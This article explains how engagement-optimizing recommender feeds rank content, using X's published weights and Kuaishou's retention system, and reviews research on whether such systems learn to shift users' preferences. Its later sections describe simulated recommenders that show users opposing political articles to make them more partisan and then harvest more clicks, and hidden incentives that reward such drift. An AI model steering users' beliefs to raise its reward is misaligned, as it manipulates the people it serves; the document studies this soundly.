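# What Engagement-Optimizing Recommender Systems Show About Machine Influence on Individuals

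## What a recommender system is and how its influence is measured

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, songs, news stories, products or posts, for a particular user. The user usually gets them without typing a query. The technique goes back to the filtering software of the 1990s. Recommenders now fill the home screens of YouTube, Netflix, Spotify, Amazon, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and X (formerly Twitter).

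Most recommenders pursue engagement, meaning recorded behavior such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies, shares and return visits. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) write in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that operators choose these behaviors because they expect them to go along with value to the user, the company or a third party. Engagement and value are only loosely linked, since people also reply to posts that make them angry and watch videos out of temptation, as Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. An engagement record shows what someone did, but not whether they were glad of it afterwards.

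On social media, the selected items arrive as a feed, a list that the user scrolls through. An algorithmic feed orders posts by predicted engagement and often mixes in posts from accounts the user does not follow. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Users of X can switch between the two, but most seem to keep the algorithmic default. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), 76% of the active American users recruited in 2023 were on the algorithmic feed. Researchers like to use the chronological feed for comparison because it is the closest thing to an unranked feed.

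### From a click to the next recommendation

YouTube explains its recommender system using the example of a tennis fan who wants to see highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video whose thumbnail suggests it shows match footage, but finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. After a few seconds, the fan leaves and tries another video. Eventually the fan finds real footage and watches 20 minutes of it.

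The clicks in the record all look the same, but the watch times differ, and since 2012 YouTube has used watch time to infer which videos a viewer valued. The software also compares the fan's history with those of people who watch similar things. If many of them like jazz, a jazz video may appear on the fan's homepage even though the fan has never played one. YouTube bases the homepage mainly on watch history, and the "Up Next" panel, which suggests what to play after the current video, mainly on that video. It then adds whatever the fan picks to the watch history and uses it to make the next list.

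### Why recommenders count as evidence

This loop runs on more individual data than any laboratory could collect. Meta's apps (Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp) averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, and YouTube counts more than 80 billion signals a day. A large platform also runs hundreds of experiments every week and makes few of the results public, according to Thorburn, Stray and Bengani (2024), in *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency*.

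The commercial motive is also clear. Meta (2025) told investors that its recommenders had increased time spent on Facebook by 5% and on Threads, its text-based network, by 10% in a single quarter. For the same quarter a year later, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26%. If a machine that optimizes using records of individual behavior can change what people do, believe and want, there has been ample opportunity to observe this in recommender systems. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) treats recommender design as a case of the value alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system act on the values of the people it works for.

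This evidence has a serious limit, though, because companies built most of these systems to hold attention and few to persuade anyone of a chosen view. YouTube, for example, gives its algorithm two goals, to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction. Deliberate attempts at influence are rare in the public record. The two largest identified in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) were both at Facebook. One was a message at the top of the feed that raised voter turnout, and the other was a manipulation of the feed's emotional tone that altered the emotions users expressed in their own posts. So a study that finds a feed barely moved opinion has measured a side effect, and it doesn't establish how much a system could move opinion if someone designed it to.

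### Four things a system may change

People who argue about the influence of recommenders are often arguing about different things. It helps to distinguish four of them, and the example of the tennis fan can illustrate each one.

- **Exposure** is what the platform shows a user, whether or not it has any effect. The fan's homepage fills up with tennis. The idea of a filter bubble, in which personalization narrows what a person sees, is in the first place a claim about exposure.
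- **Behavior** is what the user does: clicking, watching, buying, following, voting. The fan watches an extra hour of tennis a week.
- **Beliefs** are what the user takes to be true. The fan comes to think that a certain player cheats.
- **Preferences** are what the user wants. Offered tennis and football side by side on some other service, the fan now picks tennis more often than before.

A change in preferences, or preference shift, is the hardest of these to observe. Researchers mostly have records of behavior, which don't always show what people want. The extra hour of tennis may only mean that the homepage offered little else. The computer scientist Stuart Russell claims that a system rewarded for clicks may learn to make its users more predictable. His claim is about preferences, so an increase in clicks would not show whether he is right.

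Stray, Thorburn and Bengani similarly distinguish what a platform shows, what users engage with and what users think. They ask for evidence of each causal link: from engagement to the feed, from the feed to what users think, and from what users think back to engagement. The company's engineers control only the first link. The others depend on human psychology and everything else in a person's life. They criticize much of the research for documenting a lopsided feed without testing whether it changed anybody's mind. The charge that YouTube is a "great radicalizer" is true only if all three links hold.

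A change at one step in the chain does not always lead to a change at the next. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one during the 2020 US election. These users saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with ideologically mixed audiences. They spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there.

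Yet over the three-month study the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge (a matter of belief), in issue polarization (which concerns favored policies and so is closer to preference), or in feelings toward the two parties. This is one experiment in one election season, and "no significant change" means that the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero, which is weaker than showing that it was zero. Still, someone who looked only at the feeds and the time spent would have expected a different result.

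### Three kinds of study

**Observation of real users.** The simplest approach is to collect records of what people saw and did, from platforms, browser software or volunteers who share their data. With a large and representative sample, these records can show what people encounter and how exposure correlates with behavior. It is harder to establish causes from them. If our fan is shown more tennis each week and also watches more, the recommendations may have caused the increase, or the fan may be more interested because Wimbledon has started.

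*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 articles and concluded that observational studies often need other evidence to support a causal conclusion. Some observational studies are explicitly descriptive. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of which accounts Twitter made visible, describes what users experienced and does not try to separate the algorithm's effect from users' own preferences.

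In an **audit with automated accounts**, researchers open accounts, called sock puppets, let software operate them, and log what the platform recommends. Because the researchers control everything an account does, they can set up two accounts that differ in only one detail.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, audited X's personalization algorithm in the weeks after the 2024 US election. They ran 1,120 accounts, each operated by a language model with one of 14 personas, with 80 accounts per persona. Within each persona, some accounts showed X a different age, gender or location. Any systematic difference between their feeds must come from X's response to that detail, because the accounts shared a persona. A study of human users can hardly isolate this effect, since a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old also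 behave differently.

An audit that uses automated accounts can establish what content users are exposed to, but not how it changes them, because the accounts have no beliefs or wants to change. Even the exposure results depend on how closely the accounts behave like real people. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani warn that bots with rigid or random habits can greatly overstate how much extreme content a platform recommends to real people. Bots run by language models may behave more realistically than scripted ones, but they still only approximate human users. Results also go out of date quickly because platforms often change their algorithms. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that findings from such audits reproduced poorly and held only for a short time.

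**Randomized experiments.** To learn how a feed affects people, researchers have to vary the feed and randomly assign people to the different versions. With enough participants, the groups will be similar on average in age, politics, taste and even traits nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the feed caused the difference. Companies routinely run these experiments, which they call A/B tests.

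Measuring a recommender's influence is harder for researchers outside the company. Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, but such collaborations are infrequent, and the company decides what researchers may test. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help by paying users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological setting for about seven weeks. That method works only for alternatives the platform already offers. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, had participants install a browser extension that reordered their X feeds as they loaded. Researchers can test far more with an extension, but extensions do not work in phone apps, which by some estimates account for more than 80% of social media use, as Thorburn and colleagues note.

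Randomization also has a weakness on a social network, because people in the comparison group follow and hear from people in the treated group. If a new feed makes some users angrier, their anger can spread to users whose feed settings never changed, and comparing the groups will miss part of the effect.

### How to read the results

Experiments report their effects in a few different units, and the same effect can look large in one and small in another.

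*Percentage points* measure the difference between two percentages. Among participants in the X experiment who started on the chronological feed, about 82% of those assigned to the algorithmic feed kept using X at least as much as before, compared with about 77% of those assigned to stay on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues report this difference as 5.2 percentage points. Relative to the 77%, it is an increase of about 7 percent.

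*Standard deviations* (SD) allow comparison between outcomes that have no natural unit in common, such as an index of engagement and an index of political opinion. The standard deviation is the typical spread of an outcome among people, and the effect is the difference between the group averages divided by that spread:

$$\text{effect in SD} = \frac{\text{average in treated group} - \text{average in comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

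If the outcome follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 SD would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. X's algorithmic feed raised an engagement index by 0.14 SD among people who had been on the chronological feed, which corresponds to roughly the 56th percentile. Few people would notice a shift of that size in themselves, but it could still matter across a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

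The *feeling thermometer* is a survey question about how warmly people feel toward a group. Pew Research Center's *Partisanship and Political Animosity in 2016* describes a version that runs from 0, "as cold and negative as possible", to 100, with 50 as neutral. Political scientists use the thermometer to measure affective polarization, the gap between warmth toward one's own party and warmth toward the other. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60.

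Typical experimental effects on this scale are small. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile and antidemocratic political posts lower in people's feeds for a week, participants rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than the comparison group did. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fits the data, ran from 0.15 to 4.06, so the effect could be close to nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The researchers also equated the effect to about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan animosity, which makes it sound much larger than two degrees out of 100.

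*Intention to treat* means comparing people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. Some participants always drift back to their old settings. They probably differ from those who don't, so if they were dropped, the groups would no longer be alike. Keeping them makes the estimated effect smaller. Suppose a feed shifts an outcome by 0.10 SD in everyone who uses it, but one in five of the people assigned to it never use it, and nobody in the comparison group does. The intention-to-treat effect is then 0.08 SD.

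In the X experiment, about 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Gauthier and colleagues estimated the effect for those people alone and found it was much the same as for all participants. The estimate for all participants is diluted by those who kept to their assigned feed less often, but it may be more useful to a company or regulator considering a new default, since real users could change the setting back.

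## How a feed turns behavior into a ranking

Each time someone opens an algorithmic feed, software chooses a few dozen posts out of many millions. Large platforms do this in broadly the same way. The software gathers candidate posts, predicts how the user would respond to each one, combines the predictions for each post into a score, and sorts the posts by score. It then records what the user does and uses that record to make the next round of predictions.

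X is the easiest platform to examine because it is the only major social network that has made parts of its ranking code public (Engadget, *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

### One trip through the pipeline

Suppose the tennis fan opens For You, X's algorithmic feed. The notes that X (2026) published with its code describe two main sources of candidate posts, a store of recent posts from accounts the fan follows and a search across the rest of the platform. A neural network converts the fan's history into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a second network converts every post into an embedding of the same length. The software multiplies the fan's list by each post's list entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the gathering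 stage in X's 2025 code produced about 1,700 candidates.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the fan has already seen, and anything from accounts the fan has blocked or muted.

X then uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chat models, to predict how the fan will respond to each candidate post. It adapted this transformer from the language model Grok-1. The model takes in the post and the fan's past likes, replies and shares. It outputs a separate probability for each thing the fan might do, such as like the post, reply, repost it, open the photo, follow the author, mute the author or report it, but has no output for the post's quality or relevance.

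To sort the posts, the software needs a single number for each, and it gets one from a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \cdot P(\text{action}_i)$$

Here $P(\text{action}_i)$ is the predicted probability that this user takes action $i$ on this post, and $w_i$ is the weight of that action. The model learns the probabilities from data, while people at the company choose the weights.

A small example shows how much that choice matters. In it, a like has a weight of 1, a reply has a weight of 10, and no other action counts.

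| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.44 |

Post B scores much higher. If a thousand similar users saw both posts, about 100 would like A and 40 would like B, but B would get 40 replies and A would get 10. The posts tie if a reply has a weight of 2, and B ranks higher at any weight above that. Nobody at the company has to prefer B or even know what kind of post it is. B might be a question that people enjoy answering or an insult to a popular player, and the formula gives both the same score if they draw the same number of likes and replies.

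After sorting, the software runs a second set of filters for things like spam and gore. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's walk-through of the version that X released in August 2026, finds that the software selects 50 posts and displays 35, so it has spares if these filters remove some. The software then places ads among the posts and can move ordinary posts so that each ad sits next to suitable content.

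As a user scrolls, the platform logs their response to each post. Scrolling past a post counts as a response, because training the model requires examples of posts that people ignored.

The log changes later feeds in two ways, one quick and one slow. The quick change happens without retraining, because the fan's history is an input to the model. Once the fan has replied to three posts about a doping scandal, the same model makes different predictions. The slow change comes from retraining, in which engineers adjust the model until its probabilities fit the logged behavior of all users more closely. A reply from the fan therefore also changes, very slightly, what the platform predicts for strangers with similar histories.

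The platform learns how people respond only to the posts it displayed, and it displayed those posts because an earlier model scored them highly. If the model wrongly predicts that the fan dislikes chess, the fan may never see a chess post, and the model may never get the data to correct the error. X partly compensates by lifting some posts from small accounts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a post with under 1,000 views from an author with under 1,000 followers can move up to around the 15th or 16th place in the feed.

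### How platforms have chosen what to count

The pipeline would work with almost any objective, and platforms have changed theirs several times.

Four years after YouTube began to rely on watch time, its engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin explained the method in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). They ranked videos by expected watch time per impression, where an impression is one showing of a thumbnail. They trained the model to distinguish clicked impressions from unclicked ones, and weighted each click by the time the viewer then spent watching.

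Suppose YouTube shows a thumbnail 1,000 times, and 50 people click and watch for four minutes each. Each click is weighted by the minutes watched, so the clicks have a total weight of 200. The 950 impressions without a click have a total weight of 950, so the model learns odds of 200 to 950, or about 0.21. The true average watch time is 200 minutes over 1,000 impressions, or 0.20 minutes per impression. The two figures are close when few people click, which is normally the case.

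In 2018, Facebook reorganized its feed around what it called meaningful social interactions. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) published the weights from internal documents. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the two people were connected. Facebook said it aimed to favor conversation over passive viewing, but angry comments earned points too.

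Twitter released its weights in 2023, along with part of its code. The formula weighted replies 27 times as heavily as likes, or 150 times if the author of the original post then interacted with the reply, according to figures that Bekavac and Mayer take from the researcher Solomon Messing. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing described the release as highly redacted and incomplete. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* praised the formula for giving a large negative weight to feedback such as "not interested", which let users train their own feeds. A second advantage was that the formula seemed to leave out passive signals such as pausing over a post. Using those signals would favor material that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share.

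### X's formula in 2026

X released a rewritten version of its code on January 20, 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). In the accompanying notes, X claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", meaning the model inputs devised by engineers. Older recommenders relied on hundreds of these, such as a reputation score for each author. The new model instead learns which parts of a user's history matter.

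People still decide how much each prediction counts in the ranking, and for a long time X kept those decisions private. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in the 2025 code, all set to a placeholder value of zero, so readers could see which actions the system predicted but not which ones raised a post's rank. X published working weights on August 13, 2026. Antipov (2026) lists the main ones in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for a Russian technology site.

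| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. People soon began to claim, wrongly, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), and X's developers added a correction to the code the next day. The average predicted probability of a report is less than a thousandth of that of a like, so for a typical post the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

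The penalty for reports matters much more for a person who seems likely to object. If the model predicts a 0.1% chance that the tennis fan will report a post, the post loses 0.234 points, about as much as a 47% chance of a like would add. Rarity probably also explains part of the gap between the weights on likes and replies, both in 2023 and now. A large weight on an uncommon action does not mean that the company values that action that much more.

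Passive attention now counts as well. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. This small weight can still affect the ranking because most posts have a low chance of a like. Taken at face value, a 2% chance of a like adds 0.01 points, the same as two and a half seconds of predicted viewing, though the real balance depends on how X scales its predictions. The Knight Institute had been glad not to find this kind of signal in its 2023 analysis.

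Several hand-written rules adjust the score after the sum. If one author has several posts being ranked, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. If two people follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20. A friend's post with a 4% chance of a reply therefore gets 0.80 points from that term, while a stranger's post with the same chance gets 0.20 before the other adjustments. A final step spreads out posts that resemble each other, which lowers the total score somewhat.

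The weights keep changing. Mick, an X user who goes through each release with Claude's help, tracked the penalty for "not interested" in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. It went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October and −55.72 in early December. The first two steps are increases of exactly 10%, which suggests that someone is adjusting the penalty and watching the results. The weight of a like has also risen, from 0.5 to 0.708, so relative to a like the penalty is smaller than it was in August (about 79 to 1, down from 86 to 1), although Mick presents the latest change as a tougher penalty.

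People who post also adapt to the weights, and the company responds. According to Mick, X now labels posts that fish for replies, and its documentation says that predicted replies to a labeled post do not count toward that post's rank. Mick could not confirm that the last switch for this rule is on. More generally, Bekavac and Mayer, who did not examine the 2026 rewrite, stress that outsiders cannot check whether the code a company releases is the code it runs.

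### Optimizing for the next visit

The weighted sum concerns one user's response to one post. A myopic recommender maximizes only this next response, while a long-horizon recommender maximizes total engagement over many future steps. Engineers usually build long-horizon recommenders with reinforcement learning, in which software takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward the actions that brought more reward.

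*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai et al., 2023) describes such a system, run by Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with roughly 400 million daily users. The company wanted users to return sooner. A return visit can't be attributed to any single video, so a model that scores videos one at a time has nothing to learn from. The engineers instead treated a user's series of visits as one decision problem with three parts.

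- The state is what the system knows when the app requests more videos: the user's profile and viewing history, the circumstances of the request, and the features of the candidate videos.
- The action is a set of weights for combining the predicted responses into a ranking. In the formula above, the software picks new values of $w_i$ for this user at this moment, a job that X's engineers mostly do once for everybody.
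- The reward depends on the time between the end of one visit and the start of the next, and a shorter gap is better.

If $T_1$ is the gap before the next visit, $T_2$ the gap after that, and so on, the system tries to minimize, in simplified form,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[T_1 + \gamma T_2 + \gamma^2 T_3 + \dots\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant visits count for less.

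This signal is hard to learn from. A gap between visits may be long because the videos were dull or because the user had an exam, so Cai and colleagues compared each gap with a prediction of how long it would normally be. They also trained separate policies for more and less active users, because heavy users return quickly whatever they see and supply most of the data. The reward arrives hours or days after the recommendations that led to it, so they added immediate rewards for watch time and interactions, which means that even a system built for retention relies partly on short-term engagement.

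In live tests against a standard method for tuning the weights, the system increased how often people opened the app, the number of daily users and the share of users who came back. The gains were all below one percent, but on an app of Kuaishou's size, a tenth of a percent of daily users is about 400,000 people. The company rolled the system out fully. This is good evidence that a platform can optimize for something as distant as the next visit and do slightly better than conventional tuning. It is weaker evidence about how strongly such a system can influence any one person, because the average change was tiny.

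Newer designs have mostly changed how the software finds and chooses items. Generative recommenders produce recommendations in roughly the way a language model produces words. *OneRec Technical Report* (Zhou et al., 2025) describes Kuaishou's version, in which one model replaces the separate stages of gathering and ranking, and engineers then refine it with reinforcement learning. The report says that time spent rose by 0.54% in the main app and by 1.24% in a lighter version. The reward in this training comes largely from predicted responses to the recommended videos, so using reinforcement learning does not by itself make a recommender long-horizon.

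*X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), from two of TikTok's data teams, describes a generative system that works only on the gathering stage. The usual method represents a user as one point in the embedding space and fetches the videos nearest to it. For someone who likes tennis and jazz, that point can land between the two, near videos that suit neither. X-Rec instead learns a probability distribution over the whole space. It first picks a broad region and then, starting from random noise, moves step by step to a specific point within it. Repeating this gives several points, some among the tennis videos and others among the jazz.

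TikTok deployed X-Rec for one category of content. Two successive launches raised engagement with that category by about 4.15% and engagement on TikTok as a whole by 0.0111%. Either the category is a very small part of TikTok, or most of the extra engagement replaced time users would have spent on other videos. Neither figure measures retention, and no published successor to Kuaishou's 2023 system appears to report a larger effect on return visits.

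### What the log leaves out

Every quantity in these systems is either something a person does on a screen or a prediction of it, so none of them is a record of belief. When the fan replies to a post accusing a player of cheating, the log records the reply, but not whether the fan now believes the accusation, rejects it, or had already heard it. A model may still learn patterns that correlate with beliefs, because people with similar opinions often respond to similar posts. Bekavac and Mayer also found that X's 2025 code labels posts as left, right or neutral, with an option, off by default, to count how many of each a user receives. A comment in the code describes the label as a metric that does not affect recommendations, and the audit found nothing in the release to contradict this. In any case, the label describes the posts a user receives, and the user may disagree with all of them.

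Regret usually isn't recorded either, since an hour the user regrets counts the same as any other. The "Not interested" button captures a little of it, but only from people who bother to press it, and only about single posts. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's algorithm treated outrage as interest, an error the formula could plausibly produce.

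Well-being is even harder to measure, since sleep, mood and friendships mostly happen away from the app. Return visits are not a reliable measure because people come back both to things that are good for them and to things they are trying to quit. A platform can ask its users, and X's code includes an occasional survey in the feed. But only some users answer, so to use the answers in ranking everyone's feed, a company has to train a model to predict what the rest would have said. The company then adds the prediction to the ranking sum, with a weight that someone has to choose.

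## Whether optimizing for engagement rewards changing the user

A recommender can get more clicks by finding items that suit the user better or by turning the user into someone who clicks more. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping control of AI, Stuart Russell argues that social media algorithms do the second. For an algorithm designed to maximize clicks, he writes, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." A platform can more easily find items that a predictable user will click. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm learns to make people extreme. Russell counts the resurgence of fascism among the results.

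Zach Groff, posting as zdgroff, quoted this passage in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021). He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but doubted that existing ones already did.

Russell's argument assumes that the system optimizes for later clicks as well as the next one, that what people want depends partly on what they have been shown, and that the system can learn this dependence from its data. The argument doesn't require anyone at the company to intend to change users.

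### A worked example

Suppose a platform shows a user one item per step. Any user clicks on neutral content with probability 0.5. An ordinary user clicks on outrage content with probability 0.4, while an "outrage fan", who has acquired a taste for it, clicks with probability 0.8. Each time an ordinary user sees outrage content, they have a 0.2 probability of permanently becoming an outrage fan.

A myopic recommender compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows neutral content. A long-horizon recommender also counts what happens later. If it shows only outrage, the user is still ordinary at step $k$ with probability $0.8^{k-1}$, so the expected number of clicks at that step is

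$$0.8 - 0.4 \times 0.8^{\,k-1}$$

This starts at 0.40 and rises to 0.48, 0.54 and 0.60 over the next three steps. The totals are:

| Steps | Clicks, neutral only | Clicks, outrage only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.21 |

Recommending outrage produces more total engagement when the system optimizes over four or more steps. After ten steps, 89% of users have become outrage fans. If the system instead optimizes over an unlimited number of steps and discounts future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, as Kuaishou's retention system does, recommending outrage is the better strategy for any $\gamma$ above 0.625.

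Each premise matters here. Without planning, the system shows neutral content. If outrage content never changed anyone, it would get only 4.0 clicks in ten steps. A system that had only ever shown neutral content would have no data showing that outrage fans exist.

Groff's main doubt was that people are hard to change. In the example, that weakens the incentive without removing it. If each showing converts an ordinary user with probability 0.02 instead of 0.2, showing outrage still increases engagement, but only if the system optimizes over at least 32 steps. The system then has to plan much further ahead and detect a much weaker effect.

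Predictability is only part of the incentive. A system that maximizes clicks gains nothing from a user who never clicks, however predictable that user is. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, makes the broader point that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. There may be more content that suits them, or they may be strong preferences, which produce more engagement than weak ones.

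### Whether the system has to plan ahead

Kuaishou trains its recommender on return visits, so at least one large company's system meets the first premise. Many other feeds are myopic, meaning that they rank by predicted responses to the next item, but these systems may still be rewarded for changing people.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that this protection can fail. They call an incentive *present* if some behavior would improve performance, *revealed* if the training method would lead a capable enough learner to that behavior, and *pursued* if the learner does it. In the worked example, the incentive to create outrage fans is present whichever recommender the platform uses, but myopic training does not reveal it.

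To test how easily a hidden incentive can affect what an agent learns, the researchers used a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains the agent half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. An agent trained only on the current round should always defect, and under ordinary training the agents did. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent's own objective stayed the same, but large populations now often learned to cooperate. Agents that had been cooperating tended to have better scores when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them.

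Q-learning, a standard method, sometimes failed even without an outer loop. With no weight on future rewards, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that cooperates on one move has usually cooperated on the move before, so Q-learning credits the current cooperation for the good position that the previous move created.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site. They designed it so that seeing a topic at the top of the page made users more interested in it, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its users' interests moved faster and further. This happened only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that, the outer loop reduced the drift. Rotating learners between environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, worked in the game but did not work well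 on the news site.

Platforms have outer loops too. A team that tests two ranking models for a month and keeps the one that brought more people back is selecting for long-run behavior, even if both models predict only the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not study this case, and a few choices between models select much less strongly than thousands of automated rounds. Still, checking a ranker's training objective isn't enough to rule the incentive out.

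### How tastes could drift without a plan

A recommender can also change people when nothing rewards it for doing so. Suppose a user becomes slightly more interested in a topic each time they click on it and slightly less interested each time they scroll past it. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) proved in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* that in models like this, the interest of a user who keeps seeing the topic will eventually move arbitrarily far from where it began. Roughly, the proof requires only a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising further and below which it always has some chance of falling further.

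In this model, the user's own psychology produces the drift, and the recommender mainly controls its speed. Jiang and colleagues simulated five recommenders that each showed a user five items at a time for 5,000 steps. Random recommendations moved interests most slowly. Two standard algorithms that learn from clicks while still trying unfamiliar items were faster. A system that knew the user's current interests exactly and always served the top five items was faster still. The fastest system picked the items whose appeal could grow most quickly, which also maximizes clicks in the long run. Better prediction therefore sped up the drift, at least when the system always served the items it predicted the user would like most. A constant supply of new items reduced the drift because it limits how often the user sees any one item.

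The myopic recommender in the worked example does something similar once it experiments. If it shows outrage content at random one time in ten to keep its estimates up to date, about 18% of users will have become outrage fans within ten steps. Outrage is now the better myopic choice for those users, and the system will serve them more of it as soon as their clicks reveal the change.

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyzes a recommender that treats users' tastes as fixed when they in fact move toward whatever it recommends. Under some conditions, the recommender still learns what the population likes. But the more it recommends items that have already done well instead of trying others, the more it can polarize users.

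Users may also resist being changed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who can consume less to limit how far their opinions drift, which reduces engagement with the platform. The worked example omits this response, so it overstates the reward for changing users who would object to the change.

This makes it harder to test Russell's claim that the system gains by changing its users. If a feed made its users more extreme, that would fit Jiang's account as well as Russell's. A shorter planning horizon would help if Russell's explanation were right, but might do nothing if Jiang's were.

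### How a system could discover the strategy

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) addresses the third premise. Its example is two students, Alice and Bob, who each clicked on the same three articles about campus politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. So something the data doesn't record, such as interest in politics, affects future clicks, and recommendations may in turn affect that interest.

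This gives a causal path from a recommendation, through the user's hidden opinions, to later clicks. User tampering is *learnable* if the system can raise its reward through that path. A system *exploits* user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions. The second definition approximates what people mean by "deliberate" manipulation without attributing intentions to software, but only someone with a simulator can train a recommender in that other world.

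Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a Q-learning recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for instance, clicked on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Drawing on research into polarization, they assumed that seeing the opposing side makes partisans favor their own side more.

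With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. It then switched to left-wing articles and got more clicks because the users had become more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists centrist articles. It behaved the same way with users who had not been in the training set.

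This is a clear case of a system giving up clicks now to change a user and get more clicks later. But the conditions favored this result. The researchers chose a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy. They avoided the deep-learning version that companies use, because it might have settled on a harmless strategy even when tampering earned more reward.

Tampering didn't earn much more reward than a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, since training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy when a harmless one was nearly as good. The small difference also suggests that a company could forbid the manipulative strategy and lose little reward.

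### Estimating the shift before deployment

Carroll and colleagues wanted a way to predict how a new recommender would change people before anyone used it. They represent a user by a hidden internal state that changes over time. Part of that state is a list of numbers, $u_t$, giving the user's preferences at step $t$. Each item is a list of the same length, $x_t$, and the engagement from choosing it is

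$$u_t \cdot x_t$$

the same sum of products that X uses to find candidate posts. A user with preferences of 0.9 for tennis and −0.2 for politics gets 0.9 from a pure tennis video and −0.2 from a pure politics one. At each step the recommender shows a slate of items, the user picks one, usually one with high engagement, and the internal state changes. The recommender sees only the slates and the picks.

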